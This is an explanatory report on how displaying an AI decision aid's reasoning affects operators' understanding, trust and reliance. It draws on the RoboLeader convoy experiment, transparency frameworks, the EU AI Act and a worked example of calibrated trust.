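# Transparency, understandability and trust in AI decision aids

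## Background: how people work with decision aids

A decision aid is a system that recommends a judgement or an action to a person, called the operator, who can accept or reject the advice. Examples include route planners, diagnostic programs in hospitals and loan-scoring tools in banks. Much of the research on decision aids concerns the display, which can show the recommendation alone or add the reasons, data and uncertainty behind it. Designers usually add this information to help operators understand the aid better and follow it when it is right. This sometimes fails, as it did in a simulation of a military convoy.

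### A convoy and its route planner

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people each guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. A planning program, RoboLeader, suggested a detour whenever the convoy came near a hazard on the map, and the operator accepted or rejected it. Over three half-hour missions, each operator received 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. A commander reported by text message whether a hazard was real or had cleared, so operators had enough information to choose correctly without RoboLeader. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions, and a new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

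The researchers varied only the wording of the suggestion. One group of 20 saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. Another group also saw the reason, such as a potential roadside bomb. The last group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. Out of six wrong suggestions, operators accepted an average of 3.25 with no reason, 1.14 with a reason, and 2.65 with a reason and the report's age.

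The researchers had added the report's age so that operators would weigh the report's quality. They think it made the message ambiguous instead, and that operators who were unsure how to interpret it deferred to the program. A six-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or it might mean that nobody had dealt with the bomb for six hours, and the display didn't indicate which.

Still, this is an inference, because nobody asked the operators what they took the age to mean. The decision times fit a misreading slightly better than inattention. In the group that saw the age, wrong acceptances took 7.9 seconds on average and correct rejections 8.1, so the people who followed bad advice were not simply accepting it without thought. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* addresses this problem of telling complacency from faulty processing of information by analysing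 eye movements in the same kind of convoy task. The benefit of giving a reason also depended on the setting. In a second experiment by Wright and colleagues, where the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on wrong acceptances.

Researchers use "transparency" to mean, roughly, how much of an aid's workings the display shows, and "understandability" to mean how well a given user can grasp them. The convoy task makes it easy to distinguish what a display shows, what the operator understands and what the operator does. Operators who saw the age of the report had the most information on their displays. It is doubtful that they understood more, since they scored no better than the other operators on comprehension questions. They also accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the operators who saw only the reason.

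### The right to say no

Srivastava and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, describe the process as a short sequence. The system queries its sensors and generates a suggestion, then a person evaluates it and decides whether any action follows by approving or vetoing it. Their examples are mission planners in aviation, loan eligibility in finance and diagnosis in medicine.

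Systems differ in how much they leave to the person, and engineers often place them on a ten-level scale, which Wright and colleagues summarise. At the first level the person does everything. Further up, the system lists the options, narrows them to a few, suggests one, and at the fifth level carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth level it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From the seventh to the ninth level it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all. At the tenth level it ignores the person.

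Decision aids operate at the second to fifth levels, where the system does not act until a person decides. RoboLeader was at the fifth level. An operator who did not acknowledge a suggestion within 15 seconds stayed on the original route. At the sixth level, a lack of response would count as consent.

Leaving the final decision with a person is a safeguard only if that person can tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice. For example, an operator who accepts everything RoboLeader suggests gets 12 of the 18 decisions right. Another operator might know that a third of the suggestions are wrong, but not which ones, and reject a third of them at random. On average, this operator would accept 8 of the 12 good suggestions and reject 2 of the 6 bad ones. That makes 10 right decisions, 2 fewer than the operator who accepts everything.

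More generally, let the aid be right with probability r, and let the operator reject a fraction q of its suggestions without regard to their quality. If there are only two options, as in the convoy task, the expected share of right decisions is

r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q = r − q(2r − 1).

Blindly rejecting suggestions lowers accuracy if the aid is right more than half the time, and the loss grows as the aid gets better. Vetoing suggestions raises accuracy only if more than half of those vetoed are wrong. The operators who saw no reasons from RoboLeader accepted just over half of its wrong suggestions, which Wright and colleagues describe as no better than chance, even though the commander's messages contained enough information to judge every suggestion.

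### Mental models and situation awareness

Operators can spot bad advice more easily if they have a sense of when the aid is likely to go wrong. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a user's internal picture of how a system works, which the user relies on to predict what it will do. In the convoy task, a useful mental model would have been simply that RoboLeader proposes a detour near a marked hazard even if the commander has just reported that the hazard has cleared. An operator who understands this knows to check the commander's messages before agreeing, while one who assumes that RoboLeader has already taken those messages into account will read the suggestion as confirmation that the danger is still there.

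A mental model is fairly general and changes slowly. The operator also needs situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on at this moment. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, adopts the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will come next. In the convoy experiment, the commander asked the operator questions to test all three. For perception, a typical question was how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. For comprehension, the commander asked about the reasoning behind the operator's choices. For projection, operators had to predict the convoy's future state from the threats ahead.

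The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. They add that people need situation awareness of the aid itself, since a person who oversees an AI system has to know its current status, what information it has and how well it is likely to perform.

But the levels do not always rise together. The operators who saw the age of RoboLeader's reports did better than the others on perception but no better on comprehension. Wright and colleagues suspect that these operators were watching their surroundings and paying less attention to the route decisions. They also point to a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, in which an intermediate level of automation improved perception but left comprehension unchanged. A person who only approves suggestions may see everything on the screen and still have lost track of what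 it means. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop".

The comprehension scores do not measure whether the operator understood RoboLeader's message, because the commander's questions were about the situation and the operator's own choices. An operator could answer those questions well and still misunderstand the message.

### Trusting an aid and following it

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust in an aid from reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the aid will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record without asking people how they feel. In Lee and See's account, a person's beliefs about the aid shape their trust, trust shapes their intention to use it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. But operators may, for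 instance, trust an automatic system and intend to use it without having time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, whatever they think of the aid.

The convoy study shows why trust and reliance should be measured separately. Operators who saw only the reason for RoboLeader's suggestions reported the least trust in it on a questionnaire, but they also accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. An evaluation based only on trust ratings would have ranked their display last, even though it was the most useful one.

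Reliance here means following the aid's advice, but some authors use the word more narrowly. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) use "reliance" only for how much an operator depends on the aid relative to other sources of information, and "compliance" for following its recommendations.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions, and the standard names for them come from Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 about automation in general. Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See give the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned while the crew failed to intervene, so that the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Chen and colleagues cross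 the operator's choice with the quality of the advice:

| The aid's advice | What the operator does | Name | In the convoy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use | Takes a detour around a real hazard |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse | Drives on towards a real hazard |
| Wrong | Overrides it correctly | Proper disuse | Stays on a route that has cleared |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | Takes a detour around a hazard that has gone |
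| Wrong | Overrides it with another mistake | Error | Cannot occur, with only two routes |

The last row matters outside the laboratory because a doctor who rightly rejects a program's diagnosis still has to find the correct one, possibly among dozens of candidates. Experiments that offer two options leave out this step.

Operators often have a reason for disuse, even when it looks like stubbornness. According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause is false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. For example, a fault might be present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm might catch 99% of faults but also sound in 1% of the checks without one. In 1,000 checks, it will sound about once for a real fault and ten times falsely. Even with this accuracy, only about one alarm in eleven is real, and an operator may well start ignoring them.

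Operators also have to weigh the aid against doing the job themselves. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes some misuse and disuse to people who do not realise they have a choice, and some to people who misjudge the value of either option. So an operator can judge the aid accurately and still use it badly because they overrate or underrate their own unaided judgement.

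### From traced rules to fluent explanations

Designers have wanted AI systems to explain themselves for almost as long as such systems have existed. MYCIN, an early medical program, used explicit if-then rules and could explain a conclusion by listing the rules that had led to it, so its explanation was a record of what the program had done. According to the National Academies, explanations of this kind improved both trust and insight into the system's reasoning, but they often gave people more than they wanted to know or presented the reasoning in a form they could not follow.

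A deep learning network learns from examples, so it has no written rules to list, and its internal calculations are hard for anyone to interpret, including the people who built it. Such a system may also keep changing as it learns, so the mental model an operator formed in training can go out of date. The National Academies therefore expect a greater need for displays and explanations that compensate for gaps in operators' knowledge. They also warn that explanations, even those with no substance, can lead people to rely on a system too much.

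Language models have changed the problem again, because they can explain almost any answer in clear prose, using the vocabulary of the reader's profession. With MYCIN, the difficulty was making an accurate record of the system's reasoning readable. A language model's explanation is already readable, but it is a further output of the model and may not describe how the model reached its answer. The National Academies describe a mechanism that seems especially relevant here, in which a system that talks "like a pilot" can gain the trust people give to pilots, whatever its explanation contains.

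Two questions recur in research on all these systems. The first is whether people who see more of an aid's reasoning understand it better when tested, or only feel that they do. The convoy experiment gives some reason to doubt that they understand it better, but it used a single task with 20 people in each group.

Chen and colleagues argue that disclosure should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the aid is. They explicitly reject the view, common among designers, that higher trust shows an explanation has worked, because people ought to trust an aid less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. Calibrated trust is hard to achieve because the same information can have opposing effects. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment in which people chose vehicles for a task with an automated adviser, starts from the problem that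 more transparency can help people use advice accurately but can also make them more inclined to agree with whatever the adviser recommends.

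## Definitions of transparency and understandability

Researchers disagree about whether transparency helps partly because they define it differently. Some use the word for the information on the screen, others for what the operator has understood, and others for how easy the underlying program is to follow. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, compared published definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability, and for each term found at least one source that defined it as how well people can understand the system. If transparency is defined this way, an experiment cannot test whether it makes an aid easier to understand, because that is already true by definition.

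### The definition by Chen and colleagues

Much of the research with operators builds on a definition that Chen and colleagues wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory. They were designing displays for people who supervise robots and unmanned vehicles, which they call agents. They defined transparency as the interface's ability "to afford an operator's comprehension" of the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In the convoy task, RoboLeader's intent is to get the convoy past a hazard, its plan is the detour, and its reasoning is that there may be a bomb on the current road. Its performance would be how often its detours are necessary.

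Chen and colleagues sort this information into three levels in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. The levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they describe what an interface provides rather than what a person knows.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. On one prototype control screen for unmanned vehicles, a dashed line on the map marks a possible route, and the line becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan.

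Level 2 gives the reasons for the proposal and the constraints behind it. Suppose a planner sends a distant vehicle to a target when another is much closer. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which larger icons mark the vehicles that would arrive sooner, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance that the nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment. Level 2 also covers information the agent lacks. For a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot, the designers used one icon for hazards, such as rough ground where the robot might overheat, and another for missing information, such as the signal strength along a route.

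Level 3 covers the outcomes the agent predicts and how likely they are. The display might show how long a plan will take, its probability of success, or a projected path with wide margins where the agent's course is uncertain. Colours can show how reliable the plan's information sources are, with green for fully reliable and red for poor.

The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. The age of RoboLeader's hazard reports is also hard to place. Chen and colleagues put a similar example, an old weather report that may no longer be accurate, under level 3 because it affects how far the operator should believe the forecast. But the National Academies describe a scheme by Endsley and Jones in which every level has its own uncertainty and the timeliness of data belongs to the first level. Two laboratories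 could therefore add the same line of text to a display and report adding different levels.

Chen and colleagues also say that a display need not have all three levels. In Endsley's model each level builds on the one before, since people can't comprehend something they haven't perceived, but the levels of SAT are "simply different aspects" of transparency. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. For RoboLeader, that might be "take the northern detour, four minutes' delay, low risk", which has levels 1 and 3 but gives no reason (level 2). Because the numbers label kinds of information, not amounts, a display with levels 1 and 3 is not obviously more or less transparent than one with levels 1 and 2.

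### Does the definition describe the display or its effect?

The phrase "afford comprehension" is a problem in this definition because it includes the effect that designers hope for. Chen and colleagues review a design that shows why, a single icon that uses panels, colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system. They point out that the icon has too many combinations to remember easily, and that two states can look almost identical.

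An icon that operators need training to understand may or may not be transparent to a new operator, depending on the definition. If a transparent display is one that operators actually comprehend, the icon becomes transparent only after enough training. The training changes nothing on the screen, so transparency under this definition can't be a property of the interface alone. If a transparent display only has to offer the necessary information, the icon is transparent from the first day, though it may be useless to the person looking at it.

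The definition still depends on the user even if "afford" means giving someone an opportunity, whether or not they take it. Stairs afford climbing to an adult even when nobody climbs them, but not to a baby. A designer would therefore have to specify which operator, with what training and how much time.

The choice between these readings matters for research because, if comprehension is part of the definition, no study could disprove the claim that transparent displays improve comprehension. Designers could say that any display that confused operators wasn't really transparent. Chen and colleagues use both readings. They seem to mean a display that operators understand when they predict that misuse and disuse will be rarer with a transparent interface. But their warning about workload treats transparency as an amount of content, since they say that increasing it "requires including more information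 in an interface".

The same shift occurs in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group. Bhaskara defines transparency as the operator's awareness of an agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intentions. But the five studies in the review varied what the agent communicated to the operator, and Bhaskara sorts their conditions into transparency levels from low to very high. Bhaskara concludes that too much transparency information may overwhelm people. This makes sense if transparency means information on a display, but not if it means awareness, because an overwhelmed operator has too little awareness.

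In practice, experimenters have to define transparency by what a display shows, because they need to set the conditions before anyone takes part and can't assign people to understand a display. A typical design, used by Mercado and colleagues and reported by the National Academies, compares level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2 together, and all three levels. This design separates the display from its possible effect on comprehension, so the experiment can find that the display had no such effect.

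This design covers only three of the seven displays that three levels can form, not counting a blank one. It leaves out the display that Chen and colleagues recommend for urgent situations, which shows the action and the outcome but not the reason. The National Academies also found that the types of information vary widely from study to study, so "high transparency" displays in two experiments may have little in common.

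This report uses "transparency" as the experimenters do, to mean how well an interface discloses an aid's intent, performance, plans and reasoning, whether or not the operator takes the information in. Assessing transparency still requires some judgement about readers, since text too small to read discloses nothing. Understandability is how well a given user can grasp how and why the aid behaves as it does. Comprehension is the correct understanding that the user has reached, as shown by a test. By these definitions, showing the age of RoboLeader's reports increased transparency, whether or not it improved comprehension.

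### Rival definitions

Lyons's 2013 account, as summarised by Bhaskara, describes transparency as running in both directions between a robot and a person. The robot should communicate its purpose, its current task, how it makes decisions and how it senses its surroundings. For example, an operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors will know to take over if someone has compromised the sensors. The robot should also show what it takes each partner's role to be, and whether it has detected that the operator is tired or distressed, in which case it might recommend taking on more of the work itself. SAT has no equivalent to this information about the human, because all three of its levels concern the agent.

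The National Academies define transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", a phrase from a 2003 book by Endsley and two colleagues, and include Chen and colleagues' definition within it. This makes understandability part of transparency rather than a possible result of it. They divide transparency into display transparency, which provides a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and explainability, which provides information, usually afterwards, about the logic behind an action or recommendation. They describe the first by its effect on the operator and the second by its content, so it remains ambiguous whether transparency means the information provided or the operator's understanding.

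The National Academies expect that operators under time pressure will rely mainly on the live display, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental models for later. They also allow for an explanation before the decision if the operator has time to absorb it. RoboLeader's reasons fit this exception because they arrived with the suggestion and were only a few words long.

In a 2009 work on the ethics of information transparency, the philosophers Turilli and Floridi define transparency, as Verhagen and colleagues summarise it, as the possibility of accessing information, intentions or behaviour that someone has deliberately revealed. This definition doesn't require anyone to understand what is revealed, so transparency is comparatively easy to verify. An auditor could establish that a bank had published its lending criteria without interviewing customers. But the bank would also meet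 the definition if it published the criteria in a 400-page manual that customers might not understand.

In *The mythos of model interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton applies the term "transparency" to the model itself. One of his tests is whether a person could step through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A short list of if-then rules would pass even if a hospital showed its doctors only the resulting risk score, while a large neural network would fail however many charts the display included. For an operator, choosing a transparent model and designing an informative display are therefore separate problems.

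### A robot in a collapsed house

Verhagen and colleagues define four terms that separate what a system does from what its user knows. Two of them, transparency and explainability, describe what the system does. Transparency is disclosing elements of the system, and explainability is clarifying those elements by showing how they cause or depend on one another. The elements can be "functional", such as goals, beliefs, decisions and actions, or "outward", such as the reasons for developing the system and its intended users. Transparency covers what the system is doing or intends, and explainability covers how and why.

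They call both of these active because the system carries them out to increase the user's knowledge. They also call them objective because neither depends on the user's perceptions or state of mind. For example, the same program could in principle disclose the same goal to an expert and a beginner.

Verhagen and colleagues call interpretability and understandability passive, because they reflect the user's state of knowledge, and subjective, because that state depends on the user's background. A system is interpretable as far as users can draw their own meaning from what it discloses. It is understandable as far as they know the disclosed elements and how those elements relate. Interpreting takes more mental effort than understanding, because users have to work out the relations themselves.

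The framework's main example is a robot that searches for victims alongside a human rescuer. If the robot decides to search the kitchen of a collapsed house but discloses nothing, the rescuer cannot interpret the decision, and the system is incomprehensible. If the robot announces that they should search the kitchen, the system becomes interpretable. The rescuer can guess, but not know, that the robot has detected something urgent there. If the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people in the kitchen, the rescuer knows the basis for the decision, and the system becomes understandable. In this framework, transparency makes an incomprehensible system interpretable, and explainability makes an interpretable system understandable.

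A second example shows how stating a goal without explaining it can mislead. The robot announces that it will save all the children first. A rescuer might conclude that the area contains many children and few adults, and plan the search accordingly. But the robot is following a norm that children are the most vulnerable, and would have the same goal if there were only one child. Adding a clause to the announcement to explain this norm would prevent the mistake.

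Verhagen and colleagues also describe what the rescuer can do at each stage. A rescuer who knows only the decision can overrule it and search the basement, or accept it and send the robot in first to check that the kitchen is safe. A rescuer who also knows the reason can challenge the decision, trace it back to the sensors, check whether the reasoning sounds valid, and predict that the robot will go wherever it detects people. In their example of a challenge, the rescuer asks about a baby trapped in the basement. This example is less convincing, because a rescuer who knew about the baby could object without hearing the robot's reason. The reason would help more in a dispute about the evidence, for instance if the rescuer knew that the two people had already left the kitchen.

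The framework is useful because it separates what a designer can set from what a researcher has to measure. Transparency and explainability are choices about the system, while interpretability and understandability are results to look for in users. The separation is not complete, because the definition of transparency covers the disclosure of "relevant" elements, and a trained firefighter and a volunteer need different information. Verhagen and colleagues accept that disclosure works best when designers tailor it to the user, so the choice of what to disclose is not objective, even if the act of disclosing may be.

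Disclosing and clarifying can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose the robot's screen had two entries, "next: search kitchen" and "two people detected in kitchen". Each entry is only a disclosure, but most rescuers would infer that the robot is going to search the kitchen because it detected people there.

A more serious gap, which Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the framework considers only users whose understanding matches the system and leaves out those who wrongly believe they understand it. For example, the robot might detect two sources of heat and report them as two trapped people. The rescuer assumes that its camera has seen them and stops looking for other evidence. Under the framework, the robot would count as understandable because it has disclosed its decision and given its reason, but the rescuer has misunderstood what the decision is based on. The claim that explanation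 leads to understanding is therefore a hypothesis. Verhagen and colleagues treat it as one elsewhere in the paper, where their list of assumptions that experiments still have to test includes the claim that explanations give users more knowledge than disclosure alone.

They also suggest that a rescue drone could disclose its decisions without explaining them when the operator is busy, and add explanations when there is more time or when the operator has a poor mental model of the drone. This resembles Chen and colleagues' advice for urgent situations, since both would drop the reason first. The convoy experiment gives some grounds for caution, because its operators were also busy and still accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when the display gave a few words of reason. The experiment didn't directly test Chen and colleagues' advice, because RoboLeader never showed a projected outcome in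 place of the reason, but it does suggest that a short reason can be worth including on a crowded screen.

### Understandability as a part of transparency

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) advises teams that develop AI for hospitals on what to prepare before clinicians evaluate a system. One of its two principles, "Transparent Design", consists of interpretability and understandability. The paper thus treats both as parts of transparency, whereas Verhagen and colleagues treat them as states of the user that disclosure and explanation may bring about.

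Bakumenko and colleagues also define interpretability and understandability differently, following earlier work by Combi and others. Interpretability is how far a user can intuit the cause of a particular decision, such as which of a patient's characteristics produced the mortality risk score shown to an intensive-care doctor. Understandability is how far a user can determine how the system works in general, such as how it combines vital signs with clinical notes. The robot's remark about two trapped people makes the robot understandable under Verhagen and colleagues' definition, but it would contribute only to interpretability under Bakumenko and colleagues' definitions, because it explains a single decision.

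The definitions also classify uncertainty differently. SAT places it in level 3 of transparency, while Bakumenko and colleagues put it under their other principle, "Operable Design", along with robustness and calibration, which means predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. They concede that clinicians may not recognise this boundary, since an earlier interview study found that doctors regard a certainty score as a kind of explanation.

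The table shows how each scheme would label three pieces of information from the rescue robot.

| Information | Chen and colleagues | National Academies | Verhagen and colleagues | Bakumenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Search the kitchen" | Transparency, level 1 | Display transparency | Transparency | The output that needs explaining |
| "Because two people are trapped there" | Transparency, level 2 | Explainability, a part of transparency | Explainability, separate from transparency | Interpretability, a part of transparency |
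| How sure the robot is | Transparency, level 3 | Transparency | No separate category | Operable design, outside transparency |

Bakumenko and colleagues write for developers, so they turn both parts of transparency into "artifacts" that a team can produce, such as a list of the factors behind a prediction or a document that describes the training data. An understandability artifact can exist before any doctor has read it, which raises the same difficulty as "affording comprehension". They acknowledge that artifacts don't replace studies of whether clinicians find the explanations usable and useful.

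### The wording of EU law

The European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be transparent, and it describes transparency partly by what it enables people to do. The European Commission's *Article 13* (consolidated text as at 27 July 2026) requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations or people who use a system in their work, so the deployer may be a hospital rather than the doctor who reads the screen.

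The rest of the article mixes the two meanings of transparency. Instructions for use must be "comprehensible to deployers", and whether they are depends on the reader. The article also lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and measures for human oversight. An inspector could check most of these items without asking whether anyone had understood them. The list also includes information about the system's capacity to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

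The article requires that deployers can interpret the system's output, which is less than understanding the system. The Act's preamble goes further, with the aim that deployers can understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are (*Recital 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon). In Bakumenko and colleagues' terms, the article is closer to interpretability and the recital to understandability.

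Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it without changing its wording. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

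The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on quality management. The others were still in development, so developers have no harmonised standard for how much transparency is "sufficient".

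## Trust, and whether information should increase it

The European Union wants AI to be "trustworthy", but *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) points out that the AI Act does not explain what it means to trust a system. The omission matters to anyone deciding what a display should disclose. A hospital might want its doctors to follow a diagnostic program more often, or to follow it only when it is right. If the display listed the program's past mistakes, doctors might follow it less often but choose better when to follow it. Whether that is a success depends on what trust is and how much of it the program deserves.

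### Confidence, willingness and action

Madsen and Gregor, who published a questionnaire on trust in 2000, give the definition that best fits an operator with a decision aid. They define trust as the extent to which a person is confident in an intelligent decision aid's recommendations, actions and decisions, and willing to act on them. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) quotes this definition. The questionnaire covers more than this definition, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggests that it measures users' mental models as much as their trust.

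Confidence in a program's advice and willingness to act on it usually go together, but not always. A surgeon may be fairly confident in a program's diagnosis and still refuse to operate based on it, because a mistake could kill the patient. A doctor on a night shift may have little confidence in the same program and follow it anyway, because treatment can't wait and nobody else is available to ask.

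Lee and See avoid this problem by defining trust only as an attitude. If trust were a behaviour, an operator who ignored a warning because three other alarms were sounding would count as distrusting it.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between colleagues as the willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, in the expectation that the person will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. Willingness alone involves no risk. A supervisor who would let an employee handle a major account takes no risk until the employee has the account. Mayer et al. propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive and act only if the trust is greater. The supervisor might therefore trust the employee equally with two accounts but hand over only the smaller one.

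They also distinguish trust from predictability. A manager who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is easy to predict, but employees become less willing to bring it. Similarly, an operator might refuse to follow an aid because they can predict its failures very well.

This definition does not easily fit software, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that people perceive as acting with a will of its own. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on a program but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that people still treat AI systems as social agents. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

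*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) connects the two definitions with the example of a driver who claims to trust the car's navigation system but stays on the usual road when it suggests another. The driver's claim expresses an attitude, while the choice of road reflects an intention. In the paper's model, the driver compares how the journey is likely to go with and without the system's help.

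Someone can therefore judge an aid accurately and still be wrong to follow it. Wisniewski and colleagues imagine an outdated navigation system that recommends local roads, which may be jammed by the time the driver gets there. The motorway would probably get the driver to work slightly early. A driver who knows exactly how unreliable the system is might still follow it because they have too little confidence in their own reading of the traffic. More information about the system wouldn't correct that mistake.

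Intentions and actions can also differ, as when an operator means to use a system but has no time to switch it on. Everett and colleagues report mismatches between stated trust and behaviour in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. In a cross-cultural study of moral advice, participants reported less trust in AI advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after receiving advice from either.

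Trust here has Madsen and Gregor's meaning, which covers confidence and willingness but not the act itself.

### Purpose, process and performance

Lee and See sort the information that people base their trust on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for what they intended. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the operator of an unmanned vehicle should know that its purpose is to detect threats along a route, whether its algorithm can identify threats in addition to watching an area, and that it tends to be unreliable on certain terrain.

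These roughly match the qualities that Mayer and colleagues think people look for in each other, which are ability, integrity and benevolence. A program has no benevolence, so Lee and See replace benevolence with the designers' intentions. Operators can take those into account only if someone has told them what the designers intended.

People also use one kind of information to infer another. An operator who knows that an aid identifies ships with an ordinary camera can guess that it will struggle in fog before it has failed there, whereas one who has seen only its results from a clear summer has no reason to expect trouble. Lee and See add that trust with several bases tends to be stable, while trust with only one can be fragile. This may be why a single failure sometimes destroys an operator's trust in a machine and sometimes barely affects it.

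Good performance on one measure may not be what the user needs. Wood, who writes mainly about military AI, draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people use the everyday vocabulary of trust to ask whether someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. A weapon system might find and hit enemy vehicles very reliably without checking for civilians nearby. A regular army might trust it and a peacekeeping force might not, even if both had the same facts about it. A single trust rating would not show what the two groups disagree about.

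### Calibrated trust and an aid that fails in fog

Trust is poorly calibrated if it exceeds the aid's capabilities, which Lee and See call overtrust, or falls short of them, which they call distrust. They add two measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in a person's trust match differences in capability, so someone who trusts a mediocre aid almost as much as a very good one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the aid less when conditions make it less capable, and more when they improve.

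An invented example shows why specificity matters. Suppose an aid helps a coastguard officer identify ships. Of 100 cases, 80 are in clear weather, where the aid is right 95% of the time, and 20 are in fog, where it is right 50% of the time. The officer, using radio reports and each ship's course, is right 75% of the time in both conditions. When the officer rejects the aid's advice, the officer's own judgement decides the case.

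| What the officer does | Advice followed | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 100 | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Never follows the aid | 0 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Follows it in clear weather only | 80 | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| Follows it in fog only | 20 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Follows a random 80 cases | 80 | 72.8 | 11 | 83.8 |

Following the aid in clear weather adds 80 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 16 right decisions to what the officer would achieve alone. Following it in fog loses 20 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 5. If the officer follows a share c of the advice in clear weather and a share f in fog, the expected number of right decisions is

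75 + 16c − 5f.

The best result, 91 right, comes from an officer who understands that the aid is poor in fog and rejects its advice in those conditions. This officer relies on the aid less than one who always follows it, and might well rate it lower on a trust questionnaire. The improvement comes from which recommendations the officer rejects, since rejecting the same number at random would leave only 83.8 right.

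Now suppose the display shows a fog symbol to warn that the camera can't see well. An officer might think the symbol means the aid has switched to a special fog mode, and conclude that its advice is reliable only when the symbol is present. This officer rejects the advice in clear weather, follows it in fog and gets 70 right, fewer than with no aid. The display disclosed the same limitation as before, and the officer may feel just as sure they understood it.

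A less dramatic mistake is to learn that the aid is unreliable in fog and become wary of it in general. An officer who rejects all its advice in fog will do worse than one who always follows it if they also reject its advice in more than 25 of the 80 clear-weather cases.

The right policy also depends on how good the alternative is, as in Wisniewski and colleagues' example of the driver. If the officer's own judgement were right only 40% of the time in fog, following the aid would be better even there, although half its advice would be wrong.

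Even the officer who gets 91 right accepts four wrong recommendations in clear weather, because a rule about the weather can't identify them. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that research on decision support mainly explains how people form trust and how that trust affects reliance, and offers less on whether a specific recommendation should be followed.

### Should disclosure raise trust?

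Many developers hope that information about an AI system will increase people's trust in it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) write in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that a common prescription is to explain how a system works and why it reached a decision, so that users understand it and trust it more. Everett and colleagues describe computer scientists who want people to trust AI so that they will adopt it. For systems that nobody can fully explain, the Wilson Center's *Developing Trust in Black Box AI* similarly recommends openness as a way to build trust in the people who made them.

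The best argument for this view is that distrust can lead to worse decisions. A coastguard officer who never follows the aid gets 75 cases right, and one who always follows it gets 86. If a display led the distrustful officer to follow every recommendation, the officer would get 11 more cases right without learning anything about fog. In workplaces where people ignore an aid that is more accurate than they are, more trust is an improvement.

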